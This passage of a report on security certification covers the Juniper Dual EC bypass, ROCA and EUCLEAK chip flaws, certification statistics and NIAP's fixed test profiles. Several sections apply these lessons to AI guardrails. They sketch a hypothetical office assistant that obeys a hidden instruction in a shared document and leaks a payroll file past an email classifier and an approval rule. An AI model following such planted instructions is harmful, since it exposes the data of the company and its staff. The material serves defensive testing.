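In 2013 a newspaper report strongly implied that the NSA had designed Dual EC to be vulnerable. Juniper told customers that ScreenOS should be safe because it used its own Q instead of the one in the standard and passed the output of Dual EC through X9.31 before using it. Juniper never explained how it had chosen its Q. X9.31 gave no protection because it never ran in the default configuration.

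The cause was a counter that two parts of the program shared. To produce 32 bytes of random data, ScreenOS should have run X9.31 four times in a loop, adding 8 to the counter each time and stopping once it passed 31. But just before the loop, the program called a routine that fetched new starting values from Dual EC and left the counter at 32, so the loop never ran. The routine also left 32 bytes of raw Dual EC output where the rest of the device read its random numbers, so the device used those bytes instead.

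The 2008 release also lengthened the random value that the device sends unencrypted at the start of a VPN connection, from 20 bytes to 32. This helped an attacker because the attack on Dual EC needs about 26 bytes. To confirm that the attack worked in practice, Checkoway and colleagues bought a Juniper device and installed a Q for which they knew d. They set up three types of VPN connection and decrypted each one using only its own recorded traffic.

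The unauthorised code that Juniper found dated from 2012, when an intruder replaced Juniper's Q in the source code with a different one. Anyone who knew the matching d could then decrypt VPN traffic until Juniper discovered the change three years later. Juniper's 2013 assurance about its own Q was therefore also wrong, because its products were by then shipping with the intruder's Q. The bypass of X9.31 was older, and as far as the researchers know, Juniper's own engineers introduced it. The researchers could not tell from the software why they did so, and Juniper did not explain.

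### Why the known-answer tests could not reveal the bypass

NIST certified devices running each of the two affected series of ScreenOS. NIST's *Certificate #1652* (2011) covers two models with ScreenOS 6.3r6, a version that came after the bypass but before the intruder's change. The certificate lists a tested random number generator and does not mention Dual EC, even among the device's unapproved algorithms. The same is true of a NIST certificate for another model with ScreenOS 6.2.0r3. A buyer would naturally have assumed that the device used the generator listed on its certificate.

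The generator had passed a known-answer test, the first stage of FIPS validation, which compares outputs with known correct ones. X9.31 must always produce the same output from the same key, seed and time value. The test is good at finding mistakes in the algorithm itself, because almost any mistake will change the output.

But the test runs the algorithm directly, so it would miss the mistake in ScreenOS, which was in the part of the program that should have called the X9.31 code. The X9.31 code itself could give the right answer every time.

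FIPS 140 also required a check that X9.31 had not produced the same output twice. In the code that Checkoway and colleagues recovered, this check was inside the loop that never ran, so it never ran either.

ScreenOS had a known-answer test for Dual EC too. Changing Q changed the correct answer, which should have made the test fail, but the intruder also changed the expected answer in the source code.

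Statistical tests on the device's random numbers would not have revealed the intruder's change, because the output of Dual EC looks random to anyone who does not know d. The researchers concluded that no test of the output could have revealed it.

Checkoway and colleagues criticise the laboratory for failing to notice that X9.31 never ran, and they urge NIST to require more thorough audits. But the mistake was hard to see. Several experienced researchers read the routine in 2015, knowing that it probably contained a bug, and missed it until Willem Pinckaers pointed it out. The paper suggests methods that depend less on a reader spotting the error. A coverage tool, which records the parts of a program that run, might have shown that the X9.31 loop did not. A reviewer could also trace every random number back to the algorithm that produced it. Either method would have tested whether the device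 used its certified generator, which the known-answer test did not check.

### Design certification and installation certification

Sometimes the certified product works as described, but hardly anyone uses it in the certified configuration. Anderson and Fuloria give the example of Microsoft's Windows NT, whose evaluation covered workstations without disks. Such a machine was useful only as a thin client, a terminal that relies on a server for programs and storage. A company that installed Windows NT on ordinary office computers was running it outside the evaluated configuration.

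Ware's distinction between certifying a design and certifying an installation helps separate these cases. An installation inspector would have spotted the Windows NT problem by looking at the computer. At a bank with a 4758, the inspector would have found the CCA running without a certificate. The inspector might not have discovered the flaw in the key halves, but could have checked which employees had permission to combine key parts and whether any of them could be alone with the card. IBM's warning in November 2001 also concerned how customers set up the system, advising them not to enable certain functions that the attack required.

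Installation certification would probably not have helped Juniper's customers, because the fault was in the software Juniper had released and their devices ran it unchanged. Only a better design certification, one that checked whether X9.31 was operating, would have caught the fault.

Ware's task force was also uneasy about combining certified and uncertified parts. It was unsure whether tests could show that the boundary between them was secure, and advised more caution as the data became more sensitive. More than 40 years later, Murdoch and colleagues wrote that there was still no general method for reasoning about systems whose parts differ in trustworthiness. They noted that Visa and MasterCard run schemes that include some certification of installations, but the results are not public.

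### How the same gaps could appear in an office assistant

Suppose a vendor tests its email classifier on a thousand known prompt injections. The classifier blocks 990, and the vendor gets a certificate reporting this result. A company then installs the classifier in its office assistant, where it reads the text of every incoming email. An employee asks the assistant to summarise a document that a supplier has shared. The document contains a hidden instruction to send the supplier the payroll file. The assistant opens the document with a file tool, so the text never goes through the classifier, and the 99% result, though still correct, doesn't apply to this attack.

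A tester could find the gap by putting a harmless, recognisable instruction in every kind of content the assistant reads, including attachments, calendar invitations, shared documents and web pages, then checking the classifier's log to see which of them it examined. Running more emails through the classifier would not reveal the gap. For outgoing data, the tester could send information through every tool that can send it out of the company and check whether the outgoing filter examined it.

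The assistant could also have the 4758's problem, where a series of permitted commands has a forbidden result. Say the company requires human approval before the assistant emails a file to an outsider, but lets it copy files between folders freely. One of those folders is shared with the supplier. The assistant follows a planted instruction to copy the payroll file there, and the supplier opens it. The assistant sent no email, so it never asked for approval. A tester who checked the email rule and the copying rule separately would find that both worked. To find the leak, the tester would have to start from the harm, payroll data reaching an outsider, and look for any sequence of actions that could cause it.

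Finally, the assistant in use may differ from the one tested, as with Windows NT. For example, the vendor might have tested the classifier with one model, two tools and an account that could read only email, while the customer uses a newer model with a dozen tools and an account that can open the payroll folder. Even with the same classifier, the newer model may follow an injected instruction that the old one ignored, and the injection can do much more damage. A useful certificate would therefore have to name the model, tools and permissions tested, so that the customer could compare them with its own assistant before switching it on, and again whenever someone adds a tool or changes the model. The Anti-Malware Testing Standards Organization (AMTSO), an industry body, has drafted rules on recording the test environment.

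## The ROCA flaw and the vulnerability record of certified products

Juniper's certified random number generator never ran, and the software that exposed the 4758's keys had no certificate. By contrast, the German chip maker Infineon's key-generating software was part of the certified product and ran as designed, but the design produced weak keys. *The Return of Coppersmith's Attack* (Nemec, Sys and colleagues, 2017) showed that an attacker could work out a private key from the public key alone. The flaw became known as ROCA, from the paper's title.

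### How the chips made their keys

To make a key for RSA, a widely used method of encrypting and signing data, a device picks two large random primes, p and q, and publishes their product N. Anyone who can factor N into p and q can forge the owner's signature and read the owner's messages.

Finding random primes is slow on a smartcard because the chip has to test many candidates. Infineon's software library, RSALib, instead built its primes from a formula, most likely to save time:

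p = k × M + (65537^a mod M)

M is the product of the first n primes (2 × 3 × 5 and so on), where n depends on the key length. "Mod M" means the remainder after division by M. The formula guarantees that none of these primes divides p, so the chip wastes less time on candidates that are not prime.

Only k and a differ from one prime to the next, and M was so large that they could vary little. In a 512-bit key, each prime has 256 bits and M has 219. That left 37 bits for k and 62 for a, so the chip chose from about 2⁹⁹ possible primes when it should have had roughly 2²⁵⁶.

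### What the keys cost to break

An attacker who guesses *a* correctly knows the remainder when *p* is divided by *M*. An algorithm that Don Coppersmith published in 1996 can then calculate the rest of *p*, as long as the known part is at least half as long as *p*. For a 2048-bit key, finding *a* would still have taken up to 2²⁵⁵ guesses.

But M was much longer than Coppersmith's algorithm needs. Nemec and colleagues replaced it with a smaller number that divides M. The primes still fit the formula, and the powers of 65537 leave far fewer different remainders when divided by the smaller number, so there are fewer to try. This reduced the work for a 2048-bit key to about 21 billion attempts, each taking a fifth of a second.

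| Key length | Longest time on one processor core | Highest cost on rented computers |
|---|---|---|
| 512 bits | 1.9 hours | $0.06 |
| 1024 bits | 97 days | $76 |
| 2048 bits | 141 years | $40,305 |
| 3072 bits | 2.8 × 10²⁵ years | out of reach |
| 4096 bits | 1.3 billion years | out of reach |

The average is half of these figures. An attacker can also divide the work among many machines, so a thousand cores would need at most 51 days to break a 2048-bit key. The 3072-bit keys were harder to break than the 4096-bit ones because they used the same M as the 2048-bit keys, which left more of each prime unknown.

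The library was in devices certified under FIPS 140-2 and at Common Criteria level EAL5+, where the plus sign means that the evaluation added requirements from beyond that level. Nemec and colleagues estimated that the flaw affected at least tens of millions of devices. They found weak keys in the chips that protect disk encryption and start-up in 10 of the 41 laptop models they examined. They also found weak keys among those that programmers use on the code-sharing site GitHub, and in the YubiKey 4, a small device for logging in and signing. None of the 13 payment cards they tested had the flaw.

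Estonia was among the worst affected, because its citizens use their identity cards to sign documents and vote online. In a sample of about 130,000 citizens, 55% had weak keys. anarc.at's *ROCA* (2017) reports that Estonia blocked the affected cards on 3 November 2017 and began issuing new certificates for them, and that officials had found no sign of identity theft.

### Why a deep evaluation missed the pattern

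A laboratory could have tested a key from one of these chips and found nothing wrong, because the key worked and both of its factors were prime. The attack did not depend on any fault in the random number generator.

The pattern appears only when someone compares many keys. For example, 65537 leaves a remainder of 10 when divided by 11, and its powers leave either 10 or 1. Since 11 is one of the factors of M, every prime from the library also left a remainder of 1 or 10. Ordinary large primes leave each remainder from 1 to 10 about equally often, so the chance that 20 in a row would leave only 1 or 10 is about one in 95 trillion.

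Nemec and colleagues worked out the formula from statistics of this kind, using keys they had exported from the cards, without seeing the library's code. A laboratory could have found the flaw with only a few dozen keys if it had thought to look at their remainders. Missing it is therefore harder to excuse than missing the weakness at Juniper, which no test of the output could have revealed.

It is unclear whether the evaluators could read the source code. Nemec and colleagues, citing a 2015 report from the German certification body, write that Infineon supplied the library for certification only in compiled form. But Thomas Roche, a researcher who later found another flaw in Infineon's software, writes that laboratories see the source code during an evaluation. Practice may have changed, or one account may be wrong.

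Secrecy probably delayed the flaw's discovery. The weak code dated from 2012 at the latest, and outsiders could not inspect it. Nemec and colleagues point out that Common Criteria rewards this secrecy, because a product earns extra points in the evaluation if its design is hard for attackers to obtain.

### How one library spread through the certificates

A smartcard product usually has several layers, such as a chip, an operating system and a passport application, often from different companies. Common Criteria allows a composite evaluation, in which a laboratory evaluates the chip first and the next vendor builds on the result. That vendor must show that it uses the chip as the chip's certificate requires, but does not have to evaluate the chip again.

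This saves much repeated work, but it also makes later laboratories unlikely to catch a mistake in the first evaluation. *Chain of trust* (Janovsky, Chmielewski and colleagues, 2024) traced the references between 5,394 certified products. The product that most others relied on, directly or indirectly, was an Infineon chip with the ROCA flaw, which had 77 products built on it. By November 2023, 23% of all smartcards with valid certificates relied on just ten components. Components with more products built on them also tended to have higher assurance levels.

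German and Dutch rules call for a new evaluation of the oldest certificate in such a chain every 18 months. In the Dutch scheme, 1% of references broke this limit, compared with 23% in the German scheme. The rule might not have helped with ROCA, since a second evaluation could have missed the same pattern as the first.

Users also had trouble finding out whether they were affected. *sec-certs* (Janovsky, Jancar and colleagues, 2023) reconstructs what happened in Estonia. In June 2017 an Austrian health provider warned all EU members about two vulnerable products, naming the company that had assembled them but not Infineon. More than a hundred certificates referred to the chips inside those products, but the certificate for Estonia's card did not, because the card used a different Infineon chip with the same library. The Estonian government learned of the problem only in early September, shortly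 before local elections with online voting.

The public certificates made it possible to trace the flaw afterwards. The sec-certs software automatically linked 16 certificates to ROCA and found another 119 that referred to those 16. Buyers of uncertified products would rarely have such records.

Guardrails could develop the same dependence. If ten vendors build their products on one certified classifier, each might pass its own evaluation by showing that it installed the classifier correctly. A planted instruction that gets past the classifier could then work against all ten products.

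### TPM-Fail, Minerva and EUCLEAK

Researchers found other serious flaws in certified security chips after ROCA. In the TPM-Fail attack, researchers recovered secret signing keys by timing a chip that had both Common Criteria and FIPS 140-2 certificates. The Minerva researchers recovered keys in much the same way from a smartcard certified under both schemes. The card was probably vulnerable because its developers had used a certified library's fast functions when they should have used its protected ones.

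A second flaw in Infineon's library became public in September 2024. In *EUCLEAK*, Roche (2024) extracted the secret key from a YubiKey 5, the successor to the YubiKey 4. Someone with that key can make a working copy of the device.

The YubiKey signs messages with a method called ECDSA. For every signature, the chip picks a new secret number t and calculates

s = (h + r × d) / t

where d is the permanent secret key, h is a number computed from the message, and r is a number computed from t. (All the arithmetic is modulo a fixed prime.) An attacker can learn s, h and r. Anyone who also learns t for a single signature can rearrange the equation and calculate d.

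Infineon's chips divided by t using the extended Euclidean algorithm, which works through a series of smaller divisions. The time each step took depended on the numbers involved. Roche held a probe over the chip, recorded its electromagnetic signal and worked backwards from the timings. Infineon had tried to prevent this by first multiplying t by a random number, but that number had only 32 bits, so an attacker could try every possible value.

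The flaw had gone undetected for 14 years and through about 80 Common Criteria evaluations, all with vulnerability analysis at or near the highest grade. In the laboratories' defence, Roche knew of no earlier attack of this kind on that version of the algorithm, and a 2020 research paper had reported that the version was considered safe. The project was also difficult and took Roche two years, with long breaks.

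EUCLEAK is less dangerous than ROCA because the attacker needs expensive equipment and a few minutes with the device. heise online's *Yubikey cloning attack* reports a severity score of 4.9 out of 10. Roche advises people to keep using affected YubiKeys because they still protect against fake login pages, which are a much more common threat. Yubico, the manufacturer, switched to its own library in May 2024, but owners cannot update older YubiKeys. Infineon's corrected library had not passed certification when Roche published.

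### What the sec-certs study measured

These are some of the worst cases, so they don't show how often certified products have vulnerabilities. The sec-certs study is the broadest attempt to measure that. Janovsky and colleagues collected every certificate on the official Common Criteria website, 1,631 active and 3,725 archived, along with the public documents for each. Their software also collects FIPS 140 certificates, but they analyzed vulnerabilities only for Common Criteria.

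The researchers compared the certificates with the National Vulnerability Database, NIST's catalogue of publicly reported vulnerabilities, which lists the products and versions affected by each one. Their software counted a match if the vendor was the same, the main parts of the version number agreed, and the product's name was similar enough to the certificate's title. Two of the researchers checked the matches for 100 certificates by hand and judged 89% of the matches correct.

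The software found at least one vulnerability for 88 of the active certificates (5%) and 274 of the archived ones (7%). These percentages are probably too low, because the software could match only 684 certificates to a product in the database, and a product with no entry cannot have a recorded vulnerability. Of those 684 certificates, 53% had at least one vulnerability. This probably overestimates the share for all certified products, because a product often gets an entry only when someone reports a vulnerability in it.

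About 41% of the vulnerabilities were public before the product received its certificate. Vendors may have fixed them before certification, and the public documents do not list the patches, so this figure does not prove that laboratories passed products with known flaws. In at least one case, though, the vendor did not fix three vulnerabilities until three years after certification, although all three were public before it.

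### Whether higher assurance levels do better

The study also tested whether products that went through stricter evaluations had fewer or less severe vulnerabilities while their certificates were valid. It used Spearman's rank correlation, which runs from −1 to 1. A negative value means stricter evaluation went with fewer or less severe vulnerabilities, and 0 means no relationship. The table gives the correlations for the assurance level and most of the individual requirements tested.

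| Requirement | Number of vulnerabilities | Average severity |
|---|---|---|
| Assurance level (EAL) | −0.02 (not significant) | −0.28 |
| Vulnerability assessment | −0.08 | −0.34 |
| Configuration management capabilities | −0.08 | −0.35 |
| Test coverage | −0.03 (not significant) | −0.33 |
| Independent testing | −0.05 | −0.29 |
| Functional specification | −0.06 | −0.24 |
| Procedure for fixing reported flaws | 0.06 | 0.14 |

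Stricter evaluation made almost no difference to the number of vulnerabilities, but the vulnerabilities in more strictly evaluated products were somewhat less severe. Janovsky and colleagues call the link with severity strong, which seems overstated, because a correlation of −0.28 means the assurance level accounts for about 8% of the variation in how products rank on severity. The result is also based on a few hundred certificates at most, since only products with at least one vulnerability have an average severity.

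The correlations do not show that the evaluations themselves made the vulnerabilities milder. A product evaluated at a high level may be simpler, or come from a vendor that was already more careful. The correlations may also reflect differences in reporting. In the last row of the table, products whose vendors had committed to a procedure for fixing flaws had very slightly more recorded vulnerabilities, plausibly because such vendors report more of what they find.

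The counts have other weaknesses as measures of security. Researchers spend more time on popular products, so an obscure firewall may have no recorded vulnerabilities because nobody has looked for them. The smartcard industry seldom reports to the database. Janovsky and colleagues found only two distinct smartcard vulnerabilities, one of them ROCA, and left smartcards out of the analysis. That removed about a third of all certificates, including most of those with high assurance levels, so the results are weak evidence about the products that laboratories examine most deeply.

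Janovsky and colleagues also count vulnerabilities outside the target of evaluation, the part of a product that the laboratory examined, because they argue that users expect the whole product to be secure. For example, the evaluation of one certified network camera assumed that no attacker could connect a malicious device to the camera's local network, so the laboratory probably never tested the network connection. Counting vulnerabilities outside the target is reasonable for judging what buyers get, but it makes the figures less useful for judging how well laboratories do the work they are given.

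### Flaws that laboratories caught before validation

Public databases record the faults that evaluators missed, but there is less public evidence of the faults they caught, because vendors normally fix these before certification and the laboratory's report stays confidential. However, the FIPS 140 programme has published some large totals for faults caught during evaluation.

In 2002 the programme's director, Annabelle Lee, presented a survey of products submitted for testing. Route Fifty's *FIPS testing finds lots of mistakes in crypto IT* (2002) reports that 80 of 164 modules had flaws in physical security, random number generation or key management. It adds that 88 of 332 implementations of individual algorithms also had flaws, and that almost every product had documentation errors.

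The share was higher still in 2011, when 61% of modules had security flaws that the vendors corrected during testing, according to the NIST handout *ITL's Cryptographic Module Validation Program (CMVP)*. The companion handout, *ITL's Cryptographic Algorithm Validation Program (CAVP)*, gives a figure of 8% for individual algorithms. A web page that NIST still had online in October 2012 gives 27%, but it may have been out of date, because that is almost exactly the 2002 result (88 out of 332, or 26.5%). If so, vendors had become much better at implementing algorithms since 2002, and the known-answer tests may be part of the reason.

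NIST concluded that without the programme, the government would have had less than a 50% chance of buying correctly implemented cryptography. This goes too far because it assumes that vendors would have sold every module as submitted. Some may have skipped their own checks because they knew the laboratory would do them. The handout also doesn't define a "security flaw" or say how many an attacker could have exploited. A module that fails to erase a key when it should has a different kind of flaw from one that omits a required self-test.

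Even so, the figures are strong evidence that the laboratories do more than approve paperwork. If only one in ten of the flawed modules had an exploitable fault, testing at the 2011 rate would still have fixed about six exploitable modules in every hundred. The number could also understate the programme's effect, since a vendor that expects a test may fix problems before submitting anything. *Chain of trust* notes a similar benefit under Common Criteria, where some vendors give the certified version of a product safeguards that the uncertified version lacks.

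### The missing comparison group

This evidence does not show whether certified products are safer than uncertified ones, because none of the studies measured both. The closest is sec-certs, which found that the most common kinds of mistake in certified products, led by memory errors such as buffer overflows, were similar to those in open-source software. It did not compare how often the mistakes occurred.

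The vulnerability rate of certified products is hard to judge without the rate for similar uncertified ones. If 7% of certified firewalls had a serious vulnerability, certification would look valuable compared with a rate of 20% for similar uncertified firewalls, but like a waste of money if both rates were 7%. Even a difference between the rates could have causes other than certification. An evaluation can cost hundreds of thousands of dollars, so certified products tend to come from vendors with money to spend on security. These products also tend to protect things worth attacking, which attracts more researchers and raises the number of recorded vulnerabilities.

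A fairer test would follow the same product over time, or compare certified and uncertified products from one vendor, with the same outside team spending the same number of days attacking each. Even without such a test, ROCA and EUCLEAK show that a product with a serious flaw can pass a deep evaluation many times, and NIST's figures show that many products reach the laboratory with faults that are fixed before they leave. A buyer therefore has some reason to prefer a certified product to an otherwise identical untested one, but no basis for estimating how much safer it is.

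## The US move to one fixed set of tests for each type of product

NIAP, which runs the US Common Criteria scheme, replaced assurance levels with one set of requirements and tests for each type of product. A firewall certified in the United States today therefore has no grade like the EAL5+ held by Infineon's flawed chips, which is one of the higher assurance levels.

### Why NIAP gave up assurance levels

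An assurance level reflected how deeply a laboratory had examined a product, but the vendor decided much of what the laboratory examined. Two firewalls could both be certified at EAL4 even if one vendor claimed that its firewall protected the administrator's login against password guessing and the other claimed only that its firewall filtered traffic and kept a log. A buyer who compared only the levels would have missed this difference. The equipment vendor Black Box said such differences made comparisons very difficult.

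Critics also doubted that the grades depended much on the product itself. In Route Fifty's *Under attack*, Alan Paller of the SANS Institute, a security training organisation, complained that evaluators were "testing the paperwork". The article reports that at EAL4 and below, evaluators examined the vendor's documents and development process but not its software. On one list of 186 validated products, 181 were at these levels.

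Paller's complaint was probably too harsh. Larsen, Burton and colleagues (2006), in *Summary of the Review of the National Information Assurance Partnership (NIAP)*, found that evaluations frequently led vendors to change their products or their claims. In their review, commissioned by the US government, they called NIAP's service useful and significant, but they could not collect enough data to show that the benefits justified the cost. Jackson (2007), in *The Common Criteria*, reports that Richard Smith, a computer scientist who had worked on evaluations for a security company, concluded that evaluation produces more secure products.

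The review did find that evaluations overran their schedules and that NIAP had too few qualified people to check the laboratories' work. Federal News Network's *NSA revamps processes to more quickly approve commercial technology* lists dropping assurance levels among the changes NIAP made in response to such problems. Corsec, a certification consultancy, similarly writes in *NIAP’s Targeted Assurance Protection Profiles* that NIAP wanted evaluations to be quick and cheap so that more vendors would apply and government buyers would have more products to choose from.

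Fixed requirements could also reduce the pressure on laboratories to be lenient. Jonathan Shapiro, a computer scientist at Johns Hopkins University, told Route Fifty that vendors who could not get what they wanted from one evaluator were going to another. If every laboratory has to use the same requirements and tests, a laboratory can be lenient only by applying them less carefully.

In early 2010, NIAP announced that it would accept only products that claimed to meet a US protection profile. Route Fifty's *Changes in store for Common Criteria* (2010) reported that if no profile existed, a vendor could go no higher than EAL2, and called this a step back from mutual recognition between countries. According to Black Box, US evaluations based on assurance levels ended in 2013.

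### Exact conformance and the 2014 arrangement

Exact conformance ties the security target to the protection profile's requirements, but the vendor still has some choice. CCDB's *CC and CEM addenda* (2017), from the board that develops the standard, allows a profile to make some requirements optional and to apply others only if the vendor makes a particular choice. For example, a profile might let administrators log in through either SSH or TLS, two encrypted protocols, and a vendor that picks TLS must then meet all the detailed requirements for TLS. Partial conformance is not allowed, so a vendor cannot drop a compulsory requirement that its product fails, nor can it add a requirement of its own.

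Vendors may not claim more than the profile requires, because extra claims would make results harder to compare. Comparability matters because countries accept one another's certificates under the Common Criteria Recognition Arrangement (CCRA). In 2012 the CCRA management committee agreed that governments, vendors and laboratories should write shared profiles together. The CCRA vision statement gives the aim as "repeatable, comparable, effective evaluation results".

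Members of the CCRA previously recognised one another's certificates up to EAL4. On 8 September 2014, they ratified a new arrangement. According to *Recognition of CC (Common Criteria) certificates in the context of the CCRA*, from the German certification body BSI, the new arrangement covers certificates that strictly follow a shared profile. For other certificates, it covers only assurance up to EAL2 and the vendor's procedure for fixing flaws. Two countries had objected to the EAL2 limit.

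The 2022 edition of Common Criteria made exact conformance part of the standard. A new Part 4 explains how to write the tests, which it calls evaluation activities. The description of each test must include its purpose, what the vendor must supply, the tools and skills the evaluator needs, and the criteria for a pass. A vendor cannot add, change or remove any of these tests in its security target.

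The 2022 edition also kept assurance levels for countries that still want them. atsec (2024), a testing laboratory, calls the approach with exact conformance "specification-based" and the approach with levels "attack-based".

### What buyers gained and lost

An agency choosing between two certified firewalls can now assume both met the same requirements, apart from the optional ones, and went through the same tests. Vendors also find it harder to leave a product's main function out of the evaluation. atsec quotes a NIAP policy requiring the profile to cover "the primary purpose for which a product is marketed". atsec adds that NIAP may ask the vendor of a product with wireless connectivity why it has not claimed the wireless requirements. This policy evidently has limits, because NIAP certified the GoSilent Cube in 2026 with its Wi-Fi outside the evaluation.

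NIAP's brochure *Common Criteria IT Security Evaluation* (2023) also promises vendors more predictable, faster and cheaper evaluations. *US NIAP Overview* (Rolf, 2025), by NIAP's director, reports 52 protection profiles, and 81 evaluations in the 2024 fiscal year. The Orange Book produced only a handful of evaluations a year, but the higher number is not evidence that the tests are good. Vendors would apply in any case, because government policy requires security products for national security systems to go through NIAP's programme.

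The main loss is that vendors can no longer pay for a more thorough evaluation and get a higher grade. A firewall that could withstand a well-funded attacker now gets the same certificate as one that barely passes. Rolf's slides describe the profiles as minimum requirements, and exact conformance prevents vendors from claiming more than that.

It is hard to tell how much this has reduced security. The weak correlations in the sec-certs study suggest the reduction is small, but the study left out most of the products with high assurance levels.

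### How the tests work inside a laboratory

Patel tested network and server products at one accredited American laboratory between 2019 and 2021. He sorts what goes wrong in evaluations into nine classes but makes no claim about how often each occurs. Client confidentiality prevents him from naming the products he tested, so readers cannot check his examples against particular devices, though they can check the procedures he describes because the standard tests are public.

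These tests are good at catching false claims. In Patel's example of the device that supported only nine of the twelve cipher suites its vendor claimed, the evaluator's computer offers one suite at a time and records whether the device accepts it. According to Patel, vendors rarely make such false claims on purpose. The vendor may have copied the list from an older product or a specification sheet without checking the software it sent to the laboratory. Or the device may support all twelve suites, but following the vendor's instructions for reaching the evaluated configuration turns three off.

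The laboratory stops testing the affected requirements until the vendor corrects the mismatch. If the vendor deletes three suites from its list, the certificate will be accurate but the product will not have changed. That may be fine for a missing cipher suite, but it would be worse if the vendor had claimed a protection that customers needed.

Some behaviour is much harder to test, and Patel found that evaluators test it less thoroughly. Many requirements apply to a device both when it receives a connection and when it starts one. Receiving is easy to test, because the evaluator starts the connection from a laboratory computer that has the necessary tools. To test the other direction, the evaluator must make the device start a connection with particular settings, and the device may offer no convenient way to do this. Patel describes copying the testing tools onto the device and running them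 there.

Failure detection is also hard to test. A vendor may claim that its device detects when its source of randomness fails, but an evaluator often cannot make the source fail from outside the device. The vendor may then supply a special version that fails on command, so the laboratory tests something slightly different from the product on sale. The certificate shows the same pass regardless of how thorough the test was.

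Evaluators spend much of their time trying forbidden things to check that the device refuses them for the right reason. A device that receives a broken certificate chain and stops because of an unrelated error has not passed, since it might accept the next broken chain. On an encrypted connection, the reason may not be visible. When an evaluator enters a wrong password over SSH, a recording of the network traffic shows only encrypted data followed by a closed connection. The proof that the device rejected the password then depends partly on the evaluator's notes. Patel suggests that devices log the reason for every refusal.

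A guardrail test could go wrong in the same way. Suppose a tester sends the office assistant an email telling it to forward the payroll file, and the file never leaves the company. The guardrail may have blocked the attack, or the assistant may have looked in the wrong folder. A tester who checked only whether the file got out would credit the guardrail in both cases.

Patel thinks buyers misread the vulnerability analysis more than any other part of an evaluation, although he has less direct experience of it than of the other parts. In an evaluation based on a protection profile, the evaluator searches public sources for known vulnerabilities that might affect the product, then tests whether they do. As in the GoSilent evaluation, the evaluator assumes an attacker with little skill and few resources. Buyers may instead imagine skilled attackers working on the product for weeks.

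The search also depends on knowing what is inside the product. If a device contains an outdated encryption library that the vendor has not disclosed, the evaluator will not know to look up its flaws. Patel writes that, given an honest list of components, the search reliably catches their known flaws. However, it is unlikely to find a new kind of attack.

### Whether to publish the tests

Vendors can read the tests before they hire a laboratory. ND iTC, the technical community for network devices, publishes its test activities partly so that developers and users know what the laboratory will test and how deeply. Patel, who compares this to publishing an exam, advises vendors to run the tests on their own products first.

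For something like cipher suites, a vendor prepares for the tests by fixing the product. If it finds three suites missing and adds them, its customers get what it promised, and it does not matter that no laboratory saw the fault. Publishing the tests also lets outsiders criticise them, which was impossible with the secret evaluations of British card terminals.

But a vendor that knows the list has little commercial reason to look beyond it, and the list has gaps. Patel points out that the tests check requirements one at a time, so they can miss faults that appear only when two features interact. For example, one test might check that a device rejects a cancelled certificate, and another might check session resumption, a shortcut for reconnecting to a recently contacted computer. A device could pass both tests and still skip the certificate check whenever it uses the shortcut. No laboratory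 could test every combination of settings, since just 20 on/off settings have more than a million. However, they form only 190 pairs, so a laboratory could realistically test the pairs most likely to cause trouble.

A fixed set of tests can also miss new kinds of attack. For example, the American lock standards UL 437 and BHMA 156.30 covered picking but not bumping. According to Anderson and Fuloria, they did not cover vibration or ways of bypassing the mechanism either.

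Keeping the standards secret would not have solved this problem, because the same locks would have passed a secret test that covered only picking. Secrecy helps when a vendor can learn the individual test cases without gaining the ability they are meant to measure. This is hardly possible with cipher suites, since the only way to pass a test of twelve suites is to support all twelve. But a vendor can easily train a classifier on a thousand published injection emails, and it may then block all of them but miss an attack worded differently. Experiments with adaptive attacks have exposed this weakness in existing guardrails.

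### When the requirements are wrong

Checkbox compliance can start when the requirements are written. In the late 1990s Iceland set up a national medical database. According to Anderson and Fuloria, its security targets specified standard protections such as passwords and audit, but avoided considering inference controls in detail, which stop someone from working out a patient's private details by combining the answers to several permitted queries. A laboratory could have confirmed that every password rule worked while patients' privacy remained at risk.

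A fixed profile can prevent this if it includes the difficult requirement, because no vendor can then leave it out. But if the profile omits the requirement, every product of that type will have the same gap, and exact conformance will prevent a more careful vendor from adding the requirement to its own evaluation.

Government agencies, laboratories, academics and vendors all help write the profiles. Vendors know the technology best, but they may prefer requirements they can easily meet. Anderson and Fuloria describe how European profiles for electronic signature devices came to focus on smartcards after vendors lobbied vigorously. A smartcard has no trustworthy screen, so malware on the user's computer can make it sign something the user didn't intend to sign.

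Graydon and Kelly (2013), in *Using Argumentation to Evaluate Software Assurance Standards*, looked for such gaps in Common Criteria itself. They rewrote the standard as an argument that a product meeting it is adequately secure, supported by the evidence the standard requires, and then checked each step for vague terms, hidden assumptions and missing evidence. They found 121 issues, including unclear wording and failures to require evidence that would have substantially increased confidence in a product's security.

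The number depends on the analysts' judgement, and it counts weaknesses in the standard's reasoning, not vulnerabilities in products. Graydon and Kelly also left out the companion manual for evaluators, which may clarify some of the vague wording. Their study predates the 2022 edition and did not cover the evaluation of protection profiles. Even so, after governments had reviewed and revised the standard several times, there were still many places where a vendor could satisfy the text without giving buyers good reason to trust the product.

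### Europe's EUCC scheme

The European Union's certification scheme, the EUCC, still evaluates products at different depths. Regulation (EU) 2024/482, which created the scheme, builds on an older agreement between European governments and on Common Criteria, which has seven assurance levels. An applicant can write its own security target or base it on a certified protection profile. The depth of the evaluation depends on the level chosen for the vulnerability analysis, which determines how capable an attacker the evaluator has to assume.

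This approach suits a product such as a smartcard, which a thief can take home and study with expensive equipment. The vendor can ask for an evaluation against that kind of attacker and get a certificate that reflects it. But buyers have to read each security target closely, because vendors of two products at the same level may have made different claims. A deep evaluation can also miss a serious flaw, as happened with ROCA.

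A European certificate at a high assurance level may also be only partly recognised abroad, since members of the 2014 arrangement agreed to recognise levels only up to EAL2 unless the product follows a shared profile. Eurosmart (2023), an industry association, warned that international recognition of the EUCC was uncertain and that the draft did not provide for recognising profiles from outside the EU. A company that sells on both sides of the Atlantic could need two evaluations, which Common Criteria was meant to prevent.

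(Europe is also still moving to the 2022 standards. According to EUR-Lex (2025), products evaluated under them may claim conformance to profiles based on the older ones until 31 December 2027.)

### What a requirement for a classifier could assert

NIAP's approach works best when someone can list exactly what a product should do. Patel's examples are cipher suites, protocol versions and key sizes, which an evaluator can check one by one. The office assistant's rule on attachments would fit this approach well.

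A classifier, by contrast, learns its behaviour from examples, and that behaviour can change whenever the vendor retrains it. It typically fails on inputs that an attacker has designed to fool it or that differ from its training data. Nobody can list these inputs in advance, so testers have to find them.

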